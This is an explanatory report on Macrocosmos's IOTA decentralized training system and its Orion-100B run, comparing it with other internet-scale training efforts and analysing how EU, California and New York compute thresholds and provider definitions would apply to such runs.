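# Macrocosmos, decentralized training and compute-based AI governance

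## What is IOTA, and why does it matter for rules based on computing power?

Compute governance is policy by which governments observe or control AI development through chips and computing work (both called "compute"). It relies on the fact that training frontier models, the most capable of their time, has taken a very large number of specialized chips, wired closely together in buildings that are expensive, use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, enough for around 80,000 households. Few firms can afford these buildings, so a regulator has few firms to watch. IOTA, a system from the company Macrocosmos, is meant to avoid the need for such a site. It trains a single model on many separately owned machines that communicate over the ordinary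 internet, and it pays their owners in cryptocurrency.

Several policies rely on the older assumption that advanced models are trained in large clusters of chips. A compute threshold attaches legal duties to a model or its developer once training has used more than a set amount of compute. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would make cloud providers, which rent out chips, identify their customers and, in some proposals, report large training jobs. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to particular countries. *The Closing Window* (2026) says thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. IOTA is relevant to the first condition. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) argues more broadly that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training over the internet will remain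 far behind the frontier.

To judge how far behind it is, one needs a unit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) the speed of hardware. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, a good estimate of the total is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 comes from two operations per parameter for each token on the way forward through the model, a multiplication and an addition, and about four on the way back, when the training algorithm works out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI applies this to INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet on a trillion tokens, and gets 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

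The same name is often used for two kinds of training that take place across multiple sites. Distributed training runs across several distant sites under one coordinating organization. Large companies already do this, and Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Decentralized training runs over the internet on compute that many independent owners contribute. (Kryś and colleagues use a stricter definition that also rules out any central coordinator, which no training protocol had fully met when they wrote.) A network is permissionless if any machine that meets the technical rules can join without its owner needing approval. A regulator can write to the one company behind a distributed run, but a decentralized run may have hundreds of owners who have never met. Macrocosmos designed IOTA for decentralized training, but its best-known run was distributed.

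### The contest that IOTA replaced

Macrocosmos works on Bittensor, a blockchain that hosts markets called subnets. Each subnet pays tokens for one kind of computing work. Miners do the work, validators check and score it, and the scores determine the pay. On Subnet 9, the work is pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text.

In 2024, Subnet 9 was a contest in which each miner trained its own model and the best model won the reward. In Macrocosmos's technical primer, *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) report that the contest produced models of 700 million to 14 billion parameters that beat GPT-2 Large and Falcon-7B at predicting text, though these were modest baselines even in 2024. The contest also had two faults that adding miners would not fix. Each miner needed hardware large enough for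 a whole model, and the winner had good reason to hoard its model. Because only the top entry survived each step, the subnet also discarded everyone else's work, as Macrocosmos's *Why IOTA is different* acknowledges.

### One training cycle

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. IOTA splits the stack into stages and gives them to different miners, which is called pipeline parallelism. It also uses data parallelism, in that several miners train copies of the same stage on different text and combine their updates.

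A central orchestrator assigns the stages and decides when to merge the work. Quinque and colleagues chose this design over a fully peer-to-peer one because it lets them monitor every interaction. The choice also affects whom the law could address. A miner can register at any time. The orchestrator assigns it a stage, and the miner waits until the next full synchronization to copy the current weights (the values of the parameters) from miners already on that stage.

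When training begins, miners on the first stage read text and compute intermediate results, called activations, which they pass to a miner on the second stage, and so on up the stack. The last stage compares the model's predictions with the real text and computes the loss, a measure of error. Gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change, are then passed back down the stack. The route through the miners is partly random and changes during the run, so the other machines can continue if one drops out. This idea comes from an earlier method called SWARM.

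Because miners' machines run at different speeds, the orchestrator sets a minimum number of batches and starts a merge once a given fraction of miners have reached it. Slower miners' work does not count in that round. Between merges, the miners train independently, following DiLoCo, a method that reduces the number of synchronizations.

The merge also helps expose miners that falsify their results. With N miners on a stage, the system cuts the weights into N(N − 1)/2 pieces, one for each pair of miners. Both miners in a pair average the same piece from everyone's uploads, and their answers should match. Each miner shares a different piece with every other miner, so if it falsifies its results, they soon conflict with everyone else's. The duplication also protects against failures. A piece is lost only if both miners holding it fail, so with k failures the lost share is k(k − 1)/(N(N − 1)).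 If five of fifty miners failed, less than 1% of the weights would be lost.

As a second check, a validator picks a miner at random, reruns part of its training and compares the results. Miners do not know when a validator is watching. A miner that passes the check gets a score based on the number of backward passes it has completed. Miners receive tokens in proportion to their scores, which drop to zero after a fixed period. The primer admits that this system prevents miners from inventing a better training method, since a validator could not reproduce it. Quinque and colleagues also proposed CLASP, which looks for miners whose presence on a route is associated with unusually high loss, but they left it out of the first release and had tried it only on a toy simulation of 25 miners.

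### Less memory, more traffic

The main reason to split the model among participants is memory. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on Bittensor's Subnet 3 in which every participant held a full copy of a 72-billion-parameter model. Each was expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz's *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos's report on its largest model, estimates that renting such a machine costs about $50 an hour. Almost nobody can afford to join at that price, even though anyone is allowed to.

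At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes, while Nvidia's older A100 chip holds 80. A participant who holds a sixteenth of the weights needs only 12.5 gigabytes for them, which leaves room on the chip for the gradients and other data that training stores. That participant can therefore take part with one A100, which rents for about $1.25 an hour.

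Splitting the model into stages reduces the memory each miner needs but increases communication. A miner with a full copy of the model can train alone for long stretches, while a miner with one stage has to send activations onward, and gradients back, for every batch. This traffic is also harder to compress than occasional weight updates, because errors build up as the activations pass from layer to layer.

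Macrocosmos addresses this with ResBM (Residual Bottleneck Model). At the end of a stage, a small network called the encoder compresses each activation vector into far fewer numbers. Only these cross the internet, and a decoder at the start of the next stage expands them. Macrocosmos trains the encoder and decoder along with the rest of the model. Earlier bottlenecks of this kind slowed learning badly, which Macrocosmos's researchers attribute to their disrupting residual connections, which let a layer add to its input instead of replacing it. ResBM preserves part of this connection by passing the first few coordinates of the vector directly to the next stage, where zeros fill the remaining places.

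*ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) shrank the vectors from 4,096 numbers to 32, a factor of 128, in its main experiment. The model had about 2 billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens. Its final perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token (lower is better), was 21.77, against 21.75 for an uncompressed model. In a separate speed test on eight chips, the uncompressed model processed 609 tokens per second over a link of 80 megabits per second. The compressed versions processed roughly 6,800 to 7,800 over the same link, about as many as the uncompressed model processed over a data-center link.

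The speed result is the more convincing of the two. The near-tie in perplexity probably makes the method look better than it is, because the compressed model was trained with Muon, a newer optimization algorithm, and the uncompressed one with the standard AdamW. Aboudib and colleagues found that Muon speeds up learning in uncompressed models. An uncompressed model trained with Muon would presumably have beaten the compressed one, so Macrocosmos's description of the compression as "lossless" seems too strong. For Orion-100B, the company used a milder compression factor of 64, which cut each transfer between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2.

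### From the failed launch to Orion-100B

IOTA went live in early June 2025 with a target model of 15 billion parameters in five stages, and anyone could join. It collapsed almost immediately, which Cruz blames on overload and adversarial attacks. Open registration, the feature that would worry a regulator most, is also the hardest to engineer, as the attacks illustrate.

In July the team scaled back to a model of 1.5 billion parameters in three stages. Between August 2025 and April 2026 it ran more than 700 experiments at that size, and throughput rose roughly tenfold. Cruz counts almost 15 trillion tokens over the whole period. By the 6ND estimate that is about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is surprisingly large, but it was divided among hundreds of small models trained to expose faults in the system.

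Outsiders could take part through Train at Home, a Mac application. The TAO Daily, a news site that covers Bittensor favorably, reported that the application opened to the public in February 2026, and Macrocosmos' official documentation, *Subnet 9 IOTA*, describes participation as permissionless. The TAO Daily's *How IOTA is Turning People's MacBooks Into a Global AI Training Swarm* gives the best figures for a finished run, in which 815 participants trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 4.5 billion tokens over 13 days. That works out to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The lowest loss was 4.719, and the IOTA primer treats 4.5 as typical of a model early in training, so the resulting model was unlikely to be usable. The run did show that hundreds of strangers' laptops could work on one model for nearly two weeks.

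Orion-100B followed in 2026, after about a month of scaling up from the small models. It had 100 billion parameters split into 16 stages. Three replicas trained in parallel, with one A100 for each stage of each replica, or 48 in total. The chips came from several providers and were in five data centers, all in the United States, although Cruz refers to "globally distributed infrastructure" in the abstract. Their median upload speed was 856 megabits per second, which is good by household standards.

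During training the system processed about 9,000 tokens per second, on average around 65% of the speed Cruz would expect from the same kind of hardware in one place. In the best six hours, when no machine dropped out, it reached 82%. These percentages seem to cover only the training phases. An average cycle had 100.2 minutes of training and 22.2 minutes of uploading and merging weights, so counting the whole cycle would lower the 65% to about 53%. Cruz expects to recover most of the difference by merging less often, which was not tried in Orion.

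After roughly two days and 1.1 billion tokens, Macrocosmos stopped the run to save money. Its compute was

6 × 10^11 × 1.1 × 10^9 ≈ 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP

or about a hundredth of what INTELLECT-1 had used. At $1.25 per chip-hour the rent comes to some $2,900. No finished model came out of it, and none could have. Aboudib and colleagues take 20 tokens per parameter as the efficient amount of training, which for 100 billion parameters means 2 trillion tokens, and at Orion's speed those would take about seven years. Cruz is open about this and calls the run a demonstration that the system works at that size, which is a fair description.

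Orion-100B was also not permissionless. It ran on uniform rented chips with no untrusted participants, so in the terms set out above, it was distributed training on a system built for decentralized training. Cruz lists the remaining steps in order: mixed hardware, cheap instances that the provider can take back at short notice, permissionless participation, and consumer machines.

### The "largest run" and what it measures

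Cruz presents Orion-100B as, to Macrocosmos's knowledge, the largest pretraining run over the open internet. The TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* goes further and says it beats Covenant-72B "on both scale and economics". Orion has more parameters, 100 billion to Covenant's 72 billion, but Covenant trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, a thousand times as many as Orion. Compute thresholds count FLOP, and the 6ND estimate for Covenant is 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 720 times Orion's total.

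Covenant-72B was also permissionless, with at least 70 different participants over the run and an average of 16.9 contributing to each round. The run produced a finished model with public weights. Lidin and colleagues measured its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023.

Records for parameter count are easy to set in any case. The TAO Daily's *Chutes (SN64) Releases Parallax, a New Blueprint for Decentralized MoE Training* describes a test of a 176-billion-parameter model on another Bittensor subnet. The test ran for 135 steps on four machines, and its developers do not claim it was a full training run.

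IOTA lowered the cost of joining a training run from $50 an hour to $1.25, but compute cost about the same. Cruz compares $20 an hour for an Orion replica, which uses 16 chips at $1.25 each, with $50 for a Covenant participant. Those prices don't account for how much computation each does. The batch size and round length that Lidin and colleagues give imply that each Covenant participant processed about 9,300 tokens per second on a 72-billion-parameter model. An Orion replica processed about 3,000 on a somewhat larger model. In FLOP per second, the Covenant machine did between two and three times the work for two and a half times the money. For compute governance, the lower cost of joining may matter more than cheaper compute would, because it lets more people contribute.

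A newer IOTA run is closer to the original idea. On June 3, 2026, a Bittensor co-founder known online as Const started training a 3-billion-parameter model on 128 machines with 128 different owners. The TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* gives a target of 50 billion tokens. Reaching that target would take 9 × 10^20 FLOP, more than Orion used, even though the model is a thirtieth of Orion's size. No report of the run's completion has followed.

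| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train at Home, run reported February 2026 | 1.5 billion | 4.5 billion | 4 × 10^19 | Owners of compatible Macs |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | Nobody outside; rented chips |
| Const's run of June 2026 | 3 billion | 50 billion (target) | 9 × 10^20 if completed | Anyone |
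| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200s |

So far, IOTA's open training runs have been small, and its 100-billion-parameter run was closed. Macrocosmos hopes to train much larger models. Chief executive Will Squires called a projection of a trillion-parameter IOTA model between late 2026 and mid-2027 "too slow", according to The TAO Daily.

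### Selling "liquid training"

Macrocosmos now also has a commercial plan. Its paper *The Case for Liquid Training* points out that owners of AI chips must keep capacity ready for peaks in user demand, and that much of it sits idle between peaks. IOTA would use those idle hours for training and give the chips back when demand returns. In the company's illustration, an owner who raises productive use of its chips from 60% to 85% lowers the fixed cost of each useful hour by roughly 30%. The suppliers in this plan are data-center operators rather than laptop owners. A company that pools their spare capacity and sells training on it starts to resemble a cloud provider, so KYC rules might come to apply to it.

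The product needs training that survives interruption, runs on mixed hardware and tolerates slow connections. Orion-100B is good evidence that training can tolerate slow connections. All 48 chips were the same model, though the essay also cites Orion-100B as proof of training on "heterogeneous" hardware. Cruz lists both mixed hardware and interruptible machines among the steps still ahead. Investors have shown some interest. Victor notes in *Bittensor This Week* that Stillcore Capital invested in IOTA's token. Macrocosmos announced pilot customers for the second half of 2026 but has not yet named one publicly.

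## Could training over the internet reach frontier scale?

A frontier training run over the internet could fail because the connections are too slow or because nobody can gather enough chips. Epoch AI thinks engineers can probably overcome the slow connections, but doubts that decentralized projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

### Moving the data

In ordinary data parallelism, each participant computes gradients on its own share of a batch, and all of them must combine the results before anyone starts the next batch. Epoch AI worked out what this would mean at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per gradient, sending and receiving one update takes

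2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 / (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about eight days. All the updates together take more than 5,000 years, and that is only the communication.

DiLoCo, the method IOTA follows between merges, reduces how often participants exchange updates. Every participant starts from the same weights and trains alone for a set number of steps. The participants then average the changes in their weights, and a second optimizer applies the average to the shared weights, from which everyone starts again. With 500 local steps per synchronization, participants communicate 500 times less often, which reduces the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to about ten. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers used that many local steps with only a small loss of quality.

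Participants can also make each update smaller. Quantization uses fewer bits for each number, and going from 32 bits to 4 would reduce the ten years to a little over one. Sparsification sends only the largest changes. Participants usually save the rest and add it to later updates, so most of that information is delayed instead of lost. Covenant-72B combined sparsification with 2-bit quantization, which shrank each update by a factor of more than 146. Its participants trained for about 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds. The same compression with 500 local steps would bring the DeepSeek example under a month, but that combination is hypothetical, since Covenant-72B used only 30 local steps.

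Finally, machines can communicate while they compute. A later version of DiLoCo does this by synchronizing one part of the model at a time. INTELLECT-1's participants, by contrast, stopped to synchronize for about 7 minutes after every 38 minutes of training.

Epoch AI estimates that stronger quantization and some sparsification would have let INTELLECT-1's developers train a model eight times larger over the same connections, and that overlapping communication with training would double that to 16 times. Larger models need proportionally more tokens, so compute grows with the square of model size. A model 16 times larger than INTELLECT-1 would therefore take 256 times the compute, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run. To go further, developers would have to combine strong compression with many local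 steps, or use connections much faster than home internet.

### What the savings cost

In DiLoCo, the copies of the model drift apart between synchronizations, and the harm grows with the number of copies. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this with one, two, four and eight copies, synchronized every 30 steps. With eight copies, the final loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters, and 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion.

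From these results, Epoch AI calculates that going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase costs the same again, a run with 10,000 nodes needs

1.5^(log 10,000 / log 8) ≈ 6

times the compute of a centralized run to reach the same performance. This is a very long extrapolation, because Charles and colleagues tested nothing beyond eight copies. The true penalty might be smaller for frontier models, given how the gap shrank as models grew. Their largest tests leave that in doubt, though. With four copies, the loss was 0.18% above ordinary training at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% above it at 10 billion.

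A "node" in this calculation is a full copy of the model. IOTA splits each copy across several machines, 16 in Orion's case, so 10,000 machines would hold only 625 copies. The same formula gives a penalty of about 3.5 for that number. Splitting the model therefore lowers the penalty, which partly makes up for the extra traffic between stages.

### Why larger models suit the pipeline

Traffic between stages also becomes less of a burden as models grow. Doubling a model's width (the length of its activation vectors) doubles the amount of data sent between stages, but quadruples the size of the weight matrices in each layer and the work of multiplying by them. Each machine therefore computes for longer per bit it sends. Faster chips reduce this benefit because they finish computing sooner while the connection speed stays the same.

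Even so, pipeline parallelism over the internet is too slow to be practical without compression. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. The activations for one sequence of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 megabytes, which takes 5 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If every layer is on a different machine, communication takes almost three minutes per forward pass, and training requires hundreds of thousands of passes. Snewin's company, Pluralis Research, restricts the activations to a small subspace so that they can be described with far fewer numbers. This cuts each transfer to about 0.05 seconds.

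Pluralis has since used the method in a complete open run, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). The run trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second, with 63% of the efficiency of a centralized run on Nvidia's H100 chips, and its loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference. By the 6ND estimate, the run took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 40 times Orion's total. It is the best evidence so far that strangers' machines can train a split model to completion, which Macrocosmos has yet to show at a useful scale.

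Results like these have changed the argument about feasibility. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a March 2025 Transformer article, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil said that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. He explained that chips in a normal training run exchange updates several times a second, and every connection along the way adds a delay. Over long distances, even the speed of light in fiber becomes a limit. By December, Epoch AI had concluded that decentralized training at frontier scale was technically feasible.

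Erdil's objection applies most strongly to training that synchronizes at every step, which DiLoCo avoids. Epoch AI's later view fits the 2026 evidence better, since Covenant-72B and the Pluralis model both finished training. But that view is still a projection. Both runs were far below frontier scale, and Epoch AI expects some of the untested combinations of methods to fail.

### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

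Pretraining is harder to do over the internet than reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining to improve a model's reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into writing the attempts. A machine that does this has to receive new weights from time to time and send back text, but it doesn't exchange gradients with other machines. It can use weights that are a few updates old, so it can keep working while it downloads new ones.

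Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 nodes generated attempts, which the company used to further train QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the attempts took about four times as much compute as updating the weights. A December 2025 review by Epoch AI calls INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run to date. For the larger INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to a centralized setup.

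A network that does only reinforcement learning still needs a model that someone else has pretrained, but openly published models are easy to get. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the total compute, more of the training could run over slow connections.

### Gathering the chips

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than frontier runs. The largest active network, which trained Covenant-72B, had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A frontier data center such as Microsoft's site in Atlanta was about 300 times faster.

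Decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs fivefold, so the gap between them had shrunk by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI calculated that if both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

So far, 2026 has fallen behind the trend. Covenant-72B, announced in March, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI had already given for 2025. Twentyfold growth would have produced a run of around 10^25 FLOP by now, but no one has reported one. After Covenant's developers left Bittensor in the spring, their successors on Subnet 3 planned a trillion-parameter run, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The model they have released, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion parameters and came out of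 a competition to improve a model. One slow year doesn't refute a five-year trend, and a single large run could restore it. But the trend depends on a handful of small companies, and one team's departure can interrupt it.

In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. The frontier has become harder to measure, and companies may well have trained something larger without disclosing it. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) gave that figure per month and expected xAI's Colossus 2 site to more than double it by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so such a site could match Grok 4's total in less than a month.

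Some very capable models seem to need much less, however. On December 5, 2026, backslashN, in *backslashN's Shortform*, cited Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including training after pretraining. A reply points out that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Covenant-72B falls short of 10^26 FLOP by a factor of about 200, rather than 1,000. That is still a wide gap, but a network would not have to match the world's largest run to train a model that governments care about.

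### How large could a network get?

In principle, there are enough chips to train at frontier scale over the internet. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025, and each of the largest data centers held less than 2% of them. The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI also estimates that the top frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of the rest has owners with their own uses for it, so the scale of a network would depend on how much of that compute it could attract.

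Epoch AI looks at two precedents, Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A network running at that speed for 100 days could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, on the scale of GPT-4's training. Bitcoin's mining equipment and infrastructure are worth about $30 billion. Mining machines can't train language models, but the same money would pay for a gigawatt AI site capable of a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times Grok 4's total.

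From these precedents, Epoch AI infers that decentralized runs have room to grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. That period looks too long, because at 20-fold a year, runs would use up that room in 1.3 to 2.8 years. If frontier runs grew fivefold a year for five and a half years, they would pass 10^30 FLOP, hundreds of times more than a network with Bitcoin's resources could manage. A slowdown at the frontier is possible and would make catching up easier. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that even data centers lose efficiency in three-month runs beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Still, Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralized training is unlikely to catch up this decade seems right, and the slow growth in 2026 strengthens it.

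Both precedents probably overstate what decentralized training could achieve. The Bitcoin figure depends on the money buying a single efficient site, and the Folding@home figure depends on volunteers keeping up their peak speed for 100 days, with all of it going into useful training. Protein simulations can be split into jobs that a home computer finishes alone and sends back at any time, whereas machines training a model depend on one another's results throughout. Snewin reports home connections as slow as 80 megabits per second and graphics cards that differ about fivefold in speed on the same batch. In some rounds of an earlier Pluralis run, machines could average their work with only 10% of their peers. The later Pluralis run showed that good engineering can make up for much of this, but it ran at 63% of centralized efficiency and with a few hundred machines.

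### Scaling up Orion

Orion-100B gives a sense of what a large IOTA run would take. At 9,000 tokens per second, its 48 chips together achieved

6 × 10^11 × 9,000 = 5.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

A run of 10^25 FLOP, somewhat smaller than GPT-4's, would take 59 years at that speed. To finish in 100 days, Macrocosmos would need roughly 10,000 A100s at the same efficiency. Those chips would cost about $31 million at Orion's price of $1.25 per chip-hour. Matching Grok 4's compute would take half a million chips and $1.5 billion.

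Efficiency would probably fall at larger scale. The figure of 9,000 tokens per second excludes the time spent merging weights, and Orion had to synchronize only three copies of the model. If 10,000 chips held more than 600 copies and the penalty were 3.5, matching a centralized run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 14 months instead of 100 days. Merging less often would save time but would not reduce that penalty.

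Macrocosmos answers that its chips can be much cheaper. Owners of older or idle chips may accept any price that covers their running costs, and Cruz points to cloud discounts of up to 90% on interruptible machines. Over a whole cycle, Orion worked at about 53% of data-center speed, so chips of the same kind would have to cost roughly half as much to break even. With a further 3.5-fold penalty, they would have to cost about 85% less. Cruz's best-case discount would cover that, but only if thousands of machines were available at that price for months, and demand on that scale would tend to push the price up.

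Data centers can also use the newest chips, they fail in more predictable ways, and their internal networks are fast enough to support any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Companies at the frontier can afford them. IOTA therefore makes much more economic sense for a developer who wants a model well behind the frontier and can wait for it.

When the largest companies run short of power at one site, they can link several data centers over private fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites and 4,800 kilometers of cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between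 two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require sites to stay synchronized. Each group of chips trains at its own pace, and a central program merges the work of whichever groups are ready. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, the share of computing time spent on useful training rose from 40% with one group to 86% with sixteen.

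## Do compute thresholds still work when a run has no single data center?

The main compute thresholds now in law are based on the total compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are, so they already apply to decentralized training. But it is harder to say who owes the legal duties when hundreds of people trained the model, and a regulator may not notice the run at all.

### What the laws count

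The European Union uses two compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train normally counts as a general-purpose AI model. Its provider has to document it, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model free of charge under an open-source license are exempt from the first two duties.

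The second limit, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "systemic risk", and the open-source exemptions no longer apply. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models, according to its *General FAQ*. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

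The guidelines accept the 6ND estimate of training compute, or a calculation from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP/s and U the fraction of that speed they achieved. Neither formula depends on where the chips are. The 6ND estimate is much easier to calculate for an open network, because chips come and go. When a developer averages several sets of weights, the compute used to produce all of them counts, so every miner's contribution to a merge should be included in the total. Validators' reruns probably don't count, since they resemble the diagnostic tests that the Commission excludes.

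Providers should estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining starts, and they have two weeks to notify the Commission once they know it will cross 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines are written for developers who allocate their chips in advance. That isn't possible in an open network because nobody knows who will join, but whoever sets the model's size and the number of training tokens can still estimate the compute by multiplying the two.

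California's limit is ten times higher. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in the legislation archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act has the same limit and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

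President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on taking office, set one threshold for total compute and another for clusters. Under the second, as Harned describes it in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, owners had to report any single data center with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s. That capacity is equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s at the peak speed the Commission uses for the chip. A decentralized run could grow very large without any of its sites reaching that threshold. One provision, on models that might help with cyberattacks, applied the order's 10^26 threshold only to training on such a cluster, so it would have excluded decentralized runs of any size. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, kept the order's figures for clusters but dropped the condition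 that the chips be in a single data center.

### Where the runs fall

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 (EU) | Share of 10^26 (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B, as trained | 6.6 × 10^20 | 0.007% | 0.0007% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1,200% | 120% |

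Orion-100B is far below every threshold, and even a fully trained model of its size would be well short of 10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B is above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so whoever offers it commercially in Europe probably already has some duties. However, its public weights may qualify it for the open-source exemptions.

At 20 training tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 120 × N² FLOP. A model reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 290 billion parameters and 10^26 at about 910 billion. The trillion-parameter model that Macrocosmos hopes to train would exceed both thresholds if the company trained it at that ratio.

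With the penalty of 3.5 estimated above for a network of 10,000 machines, a decentralized model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be about as good as a centralized one trained with 3 × 10^24. The same threshold is therefore somewhat stricter for a network than for a company with its own data center.

### Who would be the developer?

If an open network crossed a compute threshold, the legal duties could fall on the orchestrator's operator, the subnet's owner, the miners, or whoever releases the weights.

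In the EU, the provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a consortium has different people or organizations develop a model for it, the provider is "usually the coordinator" but might be the consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case. A website that merely hosts the weights is not the provider. If Macrocosmos trained and released a model through IOTA, it would fit the description of a coordinator well because it designed the system and runs the orchestrator, while individual miners would not fit that description.

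Macrocosmos's plan to sell training to customers would change who owes the duties. When one company trains a model for another, the company that puts it on the market is the provider. A customer that released a model under its own name would therefore owe the duties, even if Macrocosmos ran all the training.

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. That person must also have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. A miner who contributes a thousandth of the work would not meet this condition, but the person who starts the run probably would. In IOTA's run of June 2026, that person was Const, though the run's target was about 100,000 times too small for the law to apply. The text of SB 53 doesn't settle whether the organizer of a network "uses" chips that belong to others. A defense lawyer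 might argue that the organizer doesn't, but that argument seems weak because companies that rent chips in the cloud don't own them either.

In an earlier version of New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, a "person" could be a "group of persons acting in concert", which would describe a network with no clear leader. The legislature has since replaced that version.

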